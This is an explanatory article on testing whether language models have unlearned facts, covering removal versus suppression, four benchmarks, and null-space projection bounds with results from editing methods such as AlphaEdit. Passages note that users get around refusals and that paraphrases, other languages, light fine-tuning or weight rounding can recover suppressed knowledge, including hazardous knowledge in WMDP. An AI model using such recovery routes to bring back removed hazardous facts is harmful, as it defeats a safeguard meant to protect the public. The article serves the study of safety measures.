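# Testing whether a language model has unlearned a fact: matrix bounds and empirical audits

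## What does it mean for a language model to have unlearned a fact?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or the knowledge of chosen facts. The idea is older than large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from large collections of text. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces the early work to privacy regulation and the need to remove particular training examples from systems already in use.

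*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives privacy, copyright and safety as reasons for making language models unlearn. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace the privacy case to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which people can ask for their personal data to be erased, for instance when they withdraw consent. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recount that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 but lost the case in court, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The safety case concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users find ways around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues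 (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge is safer even then, because it can't provide it.

The obvious way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train again. The text to be removed is the forget set, and the text to be kept is the retain set. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone, so it has learned nothing from the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with this reference. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Under the paper's definition, unlearning is exact if it produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining would, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a stated tolerance.

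Few developers can afford the retraining. *Unlearning in LLMs* calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, which rules out an older method of splitting the data into shards and retraining only on the affected shard. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and developers cannot always wait to handle them together. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a law that allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot retrain once for both. Developers must also find the text to remove before they can retrain. A single fact may come from many passages, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. Developers therefore adjust the finished model and hope that it ends up close to a retrained reference model,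 which they usually do not have.

### Three claims under one word

For example, a model's training data might include a short biography of an invented person, Lena Orvik, with three facts: she was born in Bergen, she is a novelist, and her debut novel was *The Ferry Clerk*. If she asks the developer to remove her birthplace, "Lena Orvik was born in Bergen" is the target fact, which the model should lose. Her profession and her debut are neighbouring facts, which are close in meaning to the target but which the model should keep. The forget set is the sentence about Bergen, and the retain set is all the other training data, including the rest of the biography.

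A developer who reports that a model has unlearned a fact could mean that the sentence stating the fact no longer influences the model, that nobody can recover the fact from the model, or that the model no longer states it.

Suppose first that a newspaper interview in the retain set also mentions Bergen. The interview is in the retrained reference's training data, so the reference answers "Bergen" when asked for Orvik's birthplace. A perfectly unlearned model does the same. The influence of the forget set is gone, but anyone can still get the birthplace that Orvik wanted removed. Yoon and colleagues accept this outcome because the model answers from data it is allowed to use.

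Or suppose the developer trains the model to reply that it does not know where she was born. A question in Norwegian may still bring out "Bergen", and so may a little further training on unrelated text. Yoon and colleagues collect earlier findings that paraphrases, other languages, light fine-tuning and even rounding the weights to fewer digits brought back content that had seemed lost. Suppression is the usual name for this state, in which the model stops stating a fact that can still be recovered from it.

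In the third case, the fact is beyond recovery but some of its influence remains. Suppose the developer suppresses the sentence so strongly that no question, further training or inspection of the network recovers "Bergen". The model may now give that sentence a far lower probability than it gives to sentences it has never seen. An outsider who notices this can infer that the sentence was in the training data. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. A skill learned from the training data can also remain after the content is gone. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. It might lose every worked solution and still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on them.

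If nobody can recover a fact from a model, the model normally won't state it, since asking is the simplest way to recover it. The exception is when the model guesses correctly. If the retain set describes Orvik as a Norwegian who sets her books in a western port, "Bergen" is a fair guess for a model that never read where she was born. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memory without knowing how often the retrained reference would give the same answer.

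Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of influence and call everything else by another name, such as suppression or editing. They grant that not answering is enough for many products. Their proposal would clear up a good deal of confusion, but it fits requests about documents better than requests about facts. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may derive from records nobody can identify, which leaves no forget set to exclude when retraining. Orvik's goal is closest to the second claim, which is also the hardest of the three to show because it covers every way of getting at the fact, including ways nobody has tried.

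### Is "born in Norway" part of the fact?

Bergen is in Norway. If the model loses the city, should it also lose the country?

Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France but might still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. What the model should forget about Orvik depends on why she asked. If she wants to keep strangers away from her home town, "born in Norway" is another harmless neighbouring fact that should survive. If she wants to hide where she comes from, the model must forget the country too. It may also have to forget any description of her as a Norwegian novelist, which would start to affect the sentence about her profession.

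The answer "She was born in Norway" is thus a success on one reading of the request and a leak on the other, and no measurement can determine which reading is right. If the request is to delete a document, whatever the retrained reference model outputs about Norway is correct by definition. But if it is to delete a fact, somebody has to specify before the test which answers count as leaks, because otherwise the auditor can wait for the results and choose the definition that makes them look best.

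### The benchmarks behind current tests

Most of today's tests descend from four benchmarks of 2024, and these differ in which of the three claims they can support.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers about attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They fine-tuned a model on all 200, applied an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared the result with a model trained without the removed authors. Lena Orvik could be one of these invented authors. Because the facts appear only in the fine-tuning data, retraining a reference model takes little compute. TOFU can therefore test whether the removed data still influence the model, though Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers omit the reference model and only check whether the unlearned model still gives the old answer.

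RWKU's targets are 200 of the most famous real people, about whom existing models have already learned facts. Jin and colleagues supply the target's name but no forget or retain text. They test with 13,131 probes of the target, more than half of them adversarial, and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge, which they find by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page. Retraining is not feasible here, so RWKU measures how well the knowledge stays hidden under these probes.

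MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For Harry Potter, the forget set is the novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them, so the two sets are unusually close in content. The benchmark has six criteria: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data, and the method should preserve other abilities, handle large forget sets and withstand repeated unlearning requests. MUSE includes a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues observe that it simply treats lower scores for reproducing text and answering questions as better.

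WMDP consists of 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, so that researchers can publish them. An unlearning method does well if the model's accuracy on these questions falls while its scores on general tests hold up. This criterion doesn't refer to any particular set of training documents.

The four remain in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed", and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, still evaluate on TOFU and RWKU. Newer sets mostly cover cases that these four miss. For example, DUSK, which Xu and colleagues list, has forget and retain documents that overlap in content, as Orvik's biography and the newspaper interview do.

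### How a layer turns a key into an output

Most unlearning methods change the network's weights, so it helps to know roughly what the weights do with a fact. A language model is usually a transformer, which passes each word of the input through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word's position separately. The feed-forward part has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a vector $k$, the key. The second, $W$, multiplies the key, and the layer adds the product $v = Wk$ to the state it passes to the next layer.

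*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that feed-forward layers work as a memory, and used "key" for a row of the first matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used "key" for the vector $k$ that enters the second matrix, and work on editing and projection has mostly followed this usage.

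Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored the network's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, and feed-forward layers contributed much more to the effect there than attention did. From this they infer that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

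A toy example shows why removing one fact can disturb its neighbours. Suppose keys have two entries, so $W$ has two columns, $a$ and $b$. A prompt about Orvik's birthplace produces the key (1, 0) and the output $a$. A prompt about her debut produces the key (0.6, 0.8) and the output $0.6a + 0.8b$. Shifting $a$ to remove Bergen also shifts the output for *The Ferry Clerk* by 0.6 times as much. If both prompts open with her name, their keys at the name are identical, because those keys depend only on the text up to that point, before "born" or "debut" appears.

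Describing a model's memory as having one entry per fact oversimplifies it. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of entries in a layer, and that in at least 68% of their examples the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual entries' top predictions.

### The main families of methods

Gradient-based methods run training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text; gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set. Nothing tells it where to stop, since a log-probability can fall without limit, and the damage readily spreads to the rest of the model. Developers usually add a second term that keeps performance on retained text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also slows the descent itself. Its loss is

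$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log r\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ a constant, and $r$ the probability of the forget answer divided by its probability in the original model. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in MUSE, the step has shrunk to about 18% by the time the answer is ten billion times less likely than it was.

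Representation-based methods target a model's internal states instead of its answers. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced with WMDP, originally under the name CUT. RMU changes the weights so that a chosen layer's state moves towards a fixed random vector on text to be forgotten, but stays close to its original value on retained text.

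Researchers disagree about which claim such methods are meant to support. Ren and colleagues sort the methods by intention, placing gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression, although they add that many removal methods may in effect only suppress. Yoon and colleagues judge methods by what they guarantee, and by that standard none of the three qualifies as unlearning, because none guarantees a model like the retrained reference.

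Projection-based methods restrict the weight change. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that collects the vectors entering one part of the network when the model processes retained text. The method then finds the few directions that capture most of what these vectors have in common, called the retain subspace, and lets the update act only on the component of an input outside that subspace. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) imposes a similar restriction with a formula that gives the update in one calculation, without repeated training steps.

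This kind of projection can be combined with a loss from another family. Xu and colleagues describe ReGLU, a method that uses an ordinary gradient-based loss for forgetting and keeps its updates away from the retain subspace. On WMDP, it lowered average accuracy in biology and cybersecurity to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival design with the same loss, and the model kept at least 95% of its general score. Unlike the other two families, the projection also comes with a proof that changing the weight matrix leaves its output unchanged for any input inside the retain subspace.

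## What does a matrix-level bound prove?

The proof behind projection is short and concerns a single weight matrix $W$. If a developer adds an update $\Delta W$ to $W$, the output for a key $k$ changes from $Wk$ to $Wk + \Delta W k$. The second term is the update's entire effect at this layer, and the developer wants it to be zero for retained text.

### From retained keys to a bound

The developer first runs the model on a sample of retained text and records the $N$ keys that enter the layer. Their second-moment matrix is

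$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^\top .$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and the eigenvalue $\sigma_j$ is the average squared component of the sampled keys along $u_j$. A large eigenvalue marks a direction along which retained keys tend to have large components. Unlike a covariance, $C$ is computed without subtracting the average key. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains that subtracting it would be a mistake because the layer multiplies the whole key, including the average, so the average needs protection too.

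Next the developer picks a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, and keeps the leading directions until their eigenvalues add up to at least that share of the total. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, and they span the retain subspace. The projector

$$P = I - UU^\top$$

removes from any key the component that lies in this subspace. The columns of $U$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so $U^\top U = I$ and $PU = U - U(U^\top U) = 0$.

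Finally, the developer allows only updates of the form $\Delta W = AP$, where $A$ can be any matrix of the right shape. A key in the retain subspace is a combination of the protected directions, $k = Uc$ for some $c$, and for such a key

$$\Delta W k = APUc = 0 .$$

Any other key has a remainder $Pk$ outside the subspace, and the update acts on that remainder alone:

$$\lVert \Delta W k \rVert = \lVert APk \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert \, \lVert Pk \rVert .$$

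Here $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector.

The threshold gives an average version of the same limit. Ronchetti shows that the mean of $\lVert Pk \rVert^2$ over the sampled keys equals the sum of the eigenvalues left out of $U$, which is at most $1-\tau$ times the mean of $\lVert k \rVert^2$. The mean squared change in the output is therefore at most $\lVert A \rVert^2 (1-\tau)$ times the mean of $\lVert k \rVert^2$. The projection does not limit $\lVert A \rVert$, so a developer has to measure it after the update to compute the bound.

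These bounds are all upper limits on change. Setting $A = 0$ satisfies every one of them and leaves the target fact unchanged. Removal depends on the choice of $A$, which the derivation does not address. The derivation also does not involve a retrained model, so it does not limit the distance to one.

### The bound in three dimensions

Suppose the retained text about Lena Orvik produces keys along $(1, 0, 0)$, while the prompt about her birthplace produces the target key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the layer output $v$. The projector sets the first entry of every key to zero, so the target key becomes $(0, 0.8, 0)$.

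To cancel the target's output, the developer needs an update that produces $-v$ for the target key. This one does it:

$$\Delta W k = -1.25\, k_2\, v ,$$

where $k_2$ is the second entry of whatever key comes in. At the target $k_2 = 0.8$, so the update contributes $-v$ and the new output is zero. Along the retain direction $k_2 = 0$ and nothing changes. The factor 1.25 is $1/0.8$, which makes up for the part of the target key that the projection took away.

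Without the projection, the smallest update that cancels the target is $-(0.6k_1 + 0.8k_2)v$. This update also shifts the output for $(1, 0, 0)$ by $-0.6v$.

The projected update changes the output for a key close to the retain direction, such as $(0.99, 0.1, 0.1)$, by 0.125 times the length of $v$. The bound allows a change of about 0.177 times that length because it also counts the key's third entry, which has no effect under this particular update.

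Removing a fact takes a larger update as the target key moves towards the retain direction. The smallest projected update that cancels $v$ has size $\lVert v \rVert / \lVert Pk \rVert$, where $k$ is the target key. For a target key of $(0.995, 0.1, 0)$, the factor $1/\lVert Pk \rVert$ is 10, up from 1.25, and the bound on the change for every other key grows in proportion. If the target key were $(1, 0, 0)$, the retain direction itself, no projected update could change its output.

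### Five methods built on the projector

Projection is older than unlearning in language models. Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, used it to keep later tasks from overwriting earlier ones. AlphaEdit (2024) brought it into model editing, where the aim is to replace a stored fact with another. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) describes AlphaEdit as improving on earlier editors by keeping the update orthogonal to the subspace of preserved knowledge, and adapts the idea to unlearning in two variants. Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning (NSRU) and Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) also edit weights, whereas *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu et al., 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal states as it runs.

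| Method | What it projects | What the algebra guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Weight update, on the key side | Retention |
| NSRU | Weight update, on the key side; the gradients inherit the projection | Retention |
| ZeroUnlearn | Weights, on the output side | Removal of the old output at the edited layer |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | Weight update, on the key side | Retention |
| Nullify | Activations, while the model runs | Retention, approximately |
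| OBU | Weight update, on the key side; the gradients inherit the projection in its trained version | Retention |

None of them proves both retention and removal.

NSRU, the method of *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, builds the projector $P$ into low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product becomes the weight change. In NSRU, the key passes through $P$ before it reaches the thin matrices. The gradient for the first thin matrix therefore also contains $P$, so training needs no separate step to project it.

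The effect on the target depends on the loss, which has three terms. One trains the model to give a prepared safe reply, one lowers the probability of the old answer, and one preserves answers to retained questions. The paper tested the terms on TOFU by dropping them one at a time while removing 5% of the authors. It measured extraction as the share of the old answer that the model still completes word for word. The full method reduced this from 0.96 to zero. Without the term that penalises the old answer, it was still 0.83, even with the projection in place.

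Removing the retention term while keeping the projection also lowered the overlap between the model's answers to retained questions and the correct ones, from 0.96 to 0.30. This may be partly because the retain subspace in these experiments is fairly limited. NSRU records one key per example, on TOFU the one at the last token of the prompt, so keys at other positions influence the subspace only as far as they resemble the recorded key. It also computes at most 128 directions per layer and applies its 90% threshold to the total within those 128, leaving out whatever the keys contain beyond them. The average bound with $1-\tau = 0.1$ therefore does not hold for the whole key.

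The paper also gives a first-order argument about the target, which holds for small updates. If the target's key has a component outside the retain subspace, the projected update can still change the model's preference between the safe reply and the old answer. This shows that a change is possible, but optimizing the loss still has to find a good one.

In ZeroUnlearn, Lin and colleagues reverse the construction by building $P$ from the layer's outputs for the target facts. They stack these outputs in a matrix $M_f$ and choose $P$ so that $M_f^\top P = 0$. They then multiply the old weights from the left, $W' = P\tilde{D}W$, where a formula gives $\tilde{D}$ in a single step. Every output of the new matrix is therefore perpendicular to every old target output. In the three-dimensional example, the layer's new output for Orvik's birthplace has no component along $v$.

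This is the only proof among the five methods that concerns removal, but it covers only one layer's output, and other layers may still supply the fact. The new matrix cannot produce anything along $v$ for any key, so even retained outputs lose any component they had along $v$. Lin and colleagues use a least-squares fit to 100,000 sampled entries of general knowledge to keep retained outputs close to their old values, but the fit does not guarantee this. Since $n$ facts rule out at most $n$ output dimensions, they recommend the method for small batches and test it on 50 facts at a time.

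ZeroUnlearn-GD, the version for larger batches, adds an update on the key side, as in the derivation above. Its null space consists of the directions in which the sampled keys have exactly zero eigenvalues. But a sample of 100,000 varied keys will normally span every dimension of a layer with only a few thousand. An implementation then has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, so the exact statement becomes approximate.

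Gradient descent produces the forgetting, and its results are mixed. Lin and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 facts at once from Llama-3.2-3B. On Multi-CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, the average probability of the old answer fell from 22.1% to zero. On the question-answering set ZsRE, under the same kind of constraint, it fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

Nullify takes the model's internal state $h$ at the last token of a prompt, computes a correction $Mh$, and adds a multiple of it to the state at every position of the prompt. $M$ is again a free matrix times a projector, so the algebra for $AP$ applies, with states in place of keys. Zhai and colleagues fit the free matrix by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on size). The target is the average difference between the model's state after a question with the memorised answer and its state after the same question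 with "I don't know". They subtract roughly this difference, which pushes the model towards abstaining.

The method treats the 75% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as free, however large those eigenvalues are, instead of using an energy threshold to choose which directions to protect. The correction on retained prompts is therefore small only if retained states are concentrated in the protected quarter.

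On TOFU, the projector seems to protect retained abilities well enough. Model utility, the benchmark's combined score for those abilities, stayed at 0.62 with the projector. Without it, utility was 0.36 at the best correction strength the experimenters found and 0.01 at a stronger one. Replacing the "I don't know" direction with a random one left utility near 0.60 but halved the score for forgetting, so much of the forgetting here depends on the fitted direction. The protection was weaker on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where the overlap between retained answers and the correct ones dropped from 0.999 to 0.801. Nullify doesn't change the weights, and Zhai and colleagues state that it suppresses answers only while the operator is running.

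Unlike the others, OBU takes its retained text from queries close to the target. Ronchetti uses 2,076 harmless queries, each paired with a hazardous query from the same field, so that the retain subspace covers the target's harmless neighbours, not just general text. OBU edits the attention output matrix in the last quarter of the layers. The derivation above used the feed-forward matrix, but it works for any matrix that multiplies a vector.

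There are two versions. One trains a projected LoRA update by gradient ascent on hazardous text. The other computes the edit directly as

$$W' = W - W P_f P ,$$

where $P_f$ keeps only the leading directions of the keys from hazardous text. If the target key is the only hazardous direction in the three-dimensional example, this formula subtracts $0.64v$ from the target's output and leaves $0.36v$. It lacks the factor that made up for the projection earlier, so it weakens the output without cancelling it.

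One of the paper's captions describes the perturbation of benign activations as zero, but the proof shows this only for the part of an activation inside the subspace. Only the average bound limits the change to the rest. No theorem shows that the method removes knowledge, and Ronchetti's results suggest that it suppresses the knowledge instead. In Qwen3.5-4B, the projected LoRA version cut compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the underlying facts in place.

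### How much room does projection leave?

Protecting more directions tightens the bound but leaves fewer directions available for forgetting. If the retained keys filled the whole space, $P$ would be zero and no update would be possible. Ronchetti measured how close four open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters come to this limit. The measurement used 500 harmless queries and the vectors that reach the feed-forward part at three depths, between half and three quarters of the way through the network. The last column below is the square root of $1-\tau$, which follows from the average bound.

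| Share of benign variance protected | Dimensions left free, on average | Largest possible unprotected part of a key (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.8% | 32% of its length |
| 95% | 73.4% | 22% of its length |
| 99% | 41.0% | 10% of its length |

"Variance" here means average squared length, since Ronchetti does not subtract the mean.

Going from 95% to 99% of the variance removes almost half of the free dimensions, and a typical key may still have a tenth of its length exposed. The share of free dimensions also differs a good deal between models. At 99%, it is 73% in one layer of Gemma-3-4B and 27% in one layer of SmolLM3-3B. In that Gemma layer, five of the 2,560 directions account for 90% of the variance, so even a very small subspace can reach a high percentage.

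The amount of retained text matters as much as the threshold. With 95% protection, the retain subspace took up 4.0% of the dimensions for 10 queries, 16.0% for 100 and 26.6% for 500. This share grows far more slowly than the number of queries, as Ronchetti emphasises, but it had not levelled off at 500. A developer who wants to protect everything a model knows would need many more than 500 queries.

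The layers that OBU edits appear to have more free dimensions, averaging 92.0% at 95% protection. That figure is based on 100 queries, but the edits used all 2,076, so the real share was probably smaller.

Before the edit, Granite-4.2-3B correctly answered 38.4% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 52.4% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The direct edit with 90% protection lowered the WMDP score to 28.7%, near the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 35.0%. With 99% protection, the MMLU score recovered to 47.9%, but the WMDP score rose to 36.0%. The loss on MMLU does not contradict the proof, because the retain subspace was built from the keys of OBU's harmless queries and not from the keys of MMLU questions.

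Ronchetti treats the free dimensions as evidence that projection leaves enough space for unlearning. They show that the space is not empty, but their number describes the whole layer. A developer removing one fact needs to know how much of that fact's key lies outside the retain subspace. NSRU calls this quantity null-space energy, $\lVert Pk \rVert^2$. In the three-dimensional example, two of the three dimensions are free in every case, but the energy is 0.64 for the target key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and 0.01 for $(0.995, 0.1, 0)$. A report on a projected edit should give the null-space energy for the target facts along with the number of free dimensions.

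### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The theorem for updates on the key side assumes that:

- the edited layer computes $Wk$, and the edit replaces $W$ with $W + AP$ and changes nothing else in that layer;
- $P = I - UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other;
- the key $k$ is the same before and after the edit, which holds at the first edited layer for any fixed text;
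- for the average bound only, $U$ contains the leading eigenvectors of the sampled keys' second-moment matrix, and their eigenvalues make up at least a share $\tau$ of the total.

It concludes that:

- if $k$ lies in the span of $U$, the layer's output for $k$ does not change;
- for any other key, the output changes by at most $\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert Pk \rVert$;
- over the sampled keys, the mean squared change is at most $\lVert A \rVert^2 (1-\tau)$ times the mean squared length of a key;
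- if a prompt's keys lie inside the retain subspace at every position and in every edited layer, the model's predictions for that prompt do not change, because each edited layer passes on exactly what it passed on before.

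## Why does the bound not show that a fact is gone or kept?

The theorem limits how far one update can move one layer's output for one key. A developer needs several further premises, which the theorem does not prove, to conclude that the model has lost Lena Orvik's birthplace but kept her profession and her debut.

For the neighbouring facts to survive, it must also be true that:

- prompts about those facts produce keys inside the retain subspace, or very close to it;
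- the small changes outside the subspace stay small, however many edits follow;
- a small change in a layer's output makes only a small change in the model's answer.

For the target fact to be gone, it must be true that:

- the update cancels the layer's output for every prompt that asks for the fact, including prompts the developer never tried;
- no other layer supplies the fact;
- the change is large enough to alter the answer;
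- neither the later layers nor an outside analyst can reconstruct the fact from what remains.

Researchers have tested most of these premises, but seldom in language models that have undergone unlearning. Much of the evidence comes from model editing with AlphaEdit, and some comes from image models.

### A damaged neighbour and an untouched paraphrase

In the three-dimensional example, the update $\Delta W k = -1.25\,k_2\,v$ cancels the output $v$ for the target key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and does not change the output for the retain direction $(1, 0, 0)$. The bound limits the change in output for any key $k$ to $1.25\lVert v \rVert \lVert Pk \rVert$.

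Suppose a prompt about her debut novel produces the key $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The update changes the layer's output for this prompt by $0.75\lVert v \rVert$, the most the bound allows. The output was $0.35a + 0.75v$ before the update and is $0.35a$ after it, where $a$ is the layer's output for the retain direction $(1, 0, 0)$. If naming *The Ferry Clerk* depended on the $0.75v$ term, the model has lost that fact too.

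Adding the debut prompt to the retained sample would protect the debut exactly, but it would also prevent any projected update from affecting Bergen at this layer. The keys $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ together span every key whose third entry is zero, including the target key.

Suppose that "Name the city where Lena Orvik was born" produces the key $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and, before the edit, the same output $v$. The key's second entry is zero, so the layer still returns $v$ after the update. The bound on the change in output is $0.75\lVert v \rVert$ here, so a change of zero satisfies it.

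The developer could cancel $v$ for both wordings. The smallest update that does so is $-(1.25k_2 + 1.67k_3)v$, which has size $2.08\lVert v \rVert$ instead of $1.25\lVert v \rVert$. The limit on the change for every other key therefore rises by two thirds. Even then, the update may not cancel $v$ for a third wording.

The bound holds for both prompts, even though the edit damaged a fact it should have kept and a reworded question can still retrieve the target fact.

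### How much does the projector protect?

A fact outside the sample of retained text is protected only to the extent that its keys resemble the sampled ones, as the drop in Granite's MMLU score after Ronchetti's edit showed.

Even the sampled keys are not fully protected. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that these keys typically span every dimension, as with ZeroUnlearn-GD, so an exact projector would block every edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below about 0.02 as zero.

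Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the projector this cutoff produces in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. The projector blocks the update only in the few dozen directions with eigenvalues above the cutoff. Unlike the rule of protecting 95% of the total, a fixed cutoff does not guarantee any particular share.

Yang and colleagues then compared AlphaEdit with and without the projector. AlphaEdit also penalises the size of its update, and they kept this penalty at the same strength in both versions. They measured how often the edit succeeded, how often it carried over to paraphrases, and how often neighbouring facts survived. The curves for the two versions nearly overlapped across most of the penalty strengths they tried. They conclude that most of the preservation comes from the penalty.

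The bound helps explain why this could happen. It is the product $\lVert A \rVert \lVert Pk \rVert$, in which the penalty reduces the first factor and projection reduces the second. If $P$ is nearly the identity, $\lVert Pk \rVert$ is nearly $\lVert k \rVert$ for any key that does not lie mostly in the few blocked directions, so only the penalty keeps the product small.

The conclusion needs some qualification, particularly because the paper proposes a rival method built on a better penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.00001 to 10 made a large difference, but much of that difference came from the weakest penalties, where the updates became unstable. Between 0.001 and 1, AlphaEdit's average score on CounterFact's factual statements varied by only 0.8 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

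Two of the paper's results also suggest that the projector has some effect. With the penalty at 0.001, AlphaEdit preserved 74.95% of neighbouring facts in Llama, while the same penalty without the projector preserved 72.22%. If those runs were otherwise alike, the projector accounted for almost three percentage points, a gap that is easy to miss on a graph covering such a wide range.

A lower cutoff protects more directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this, more neighbouring facts survived, but the edits succeeded much less often and carried over to fewer paraphrases. They explain that the blocked directions also contain information the edit needs. In the three-dimensional example, protecting the debut likewise made it impossible to remove Bergen.

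### Small leaks over many edits

A developer may edit the same model thousands of times, and the changes can add up even if each edit satisfies its own bound. Suppose each edit moves a retained output by 1% of its original length. After 2,000 edits, the output may have moved by 20 times that length if every edit pushed in the same direction, or by about 45% of it if the directions were unrelated.

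Liu and colleagues measured this drift in Llama-3-8B by comparing the layer's outputs for retained keys before and after editing. They call the overall size of the difference knowledge leakage. Exact projection would keep it at zero. Under AlphaEdit, leakage grew over the course of 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older editor that only penalises changes to retained outputs.

In longer runs, Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time on CounterFact and measured how often the new answer was the model's top choice. For AlphaEdit on Llama, the rate was 97.3% after 300 edits and zero after 5,000, when MEMIT's rate was still 87.1%. AlphaEdit did far better on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, with 95.9% after 5,000 edits and 82.6% after 10,000.

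The paper's own method, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but restores the penalty on changes to retained outputs. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to protect earlier edits. On Llama it reached 89.0% after 5,000 edits and 73.2% after 10,000. Without either the penalty or the protection of earlier edits, the figure after 5,000 edits was zero, and the model's MMLU score was 10 instead of 59. So projection contributed here, but the model kept working only when the developer also penalised the changes to retained outputs that projection was supposed to prevent.

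BetaEdit attaches each edit to the last token of the subject's name, which works well when every edit concerns a different subject. This is a limitation for unlearning, because facts about the same subject share a key. Orvik's birthplace and her debut have the same key at her name, so an edit there cannot target only one of them. Attaching the edits to the last token of the prompt avoids this, but many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", which makes the edits interfere with each other. After 300 edits on Llama, success was 54.7% with the last token of the prompt and 96.8% with the last token of the name. After 2,000 edits, using the prompt's last token had ruined the model.

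Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code with edits in batches of 100 and largely confirmed the original paper's results at the scale it tested. After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.25% of the edits.

But the score for neighbouring facts fell from 89.48% to 68.96%, close to the 67.88% that the original paper reported. This loss of about 20 points is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that knowledge is preserved, and it occurred at a scale where the method is considered successful. The size of the loss depends on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-3B lost 4 points on the same test, and Llama's neighbour score did not fall on ZsRE. CounterFact is the harder test because its neighbouring facts concern the same attribute of closely related subjects.

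| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, edits that succeed | 7.80% | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| Llama-3-8B, neighbouring facts | 89.48% | 68.96% | 49.49% | 52.86% |
| GPT-J, edits that succeed | 15.70% | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |
| GPT-J, neighbouring facts | 83.41% | 75.70% | 51.41% | 62.18% |

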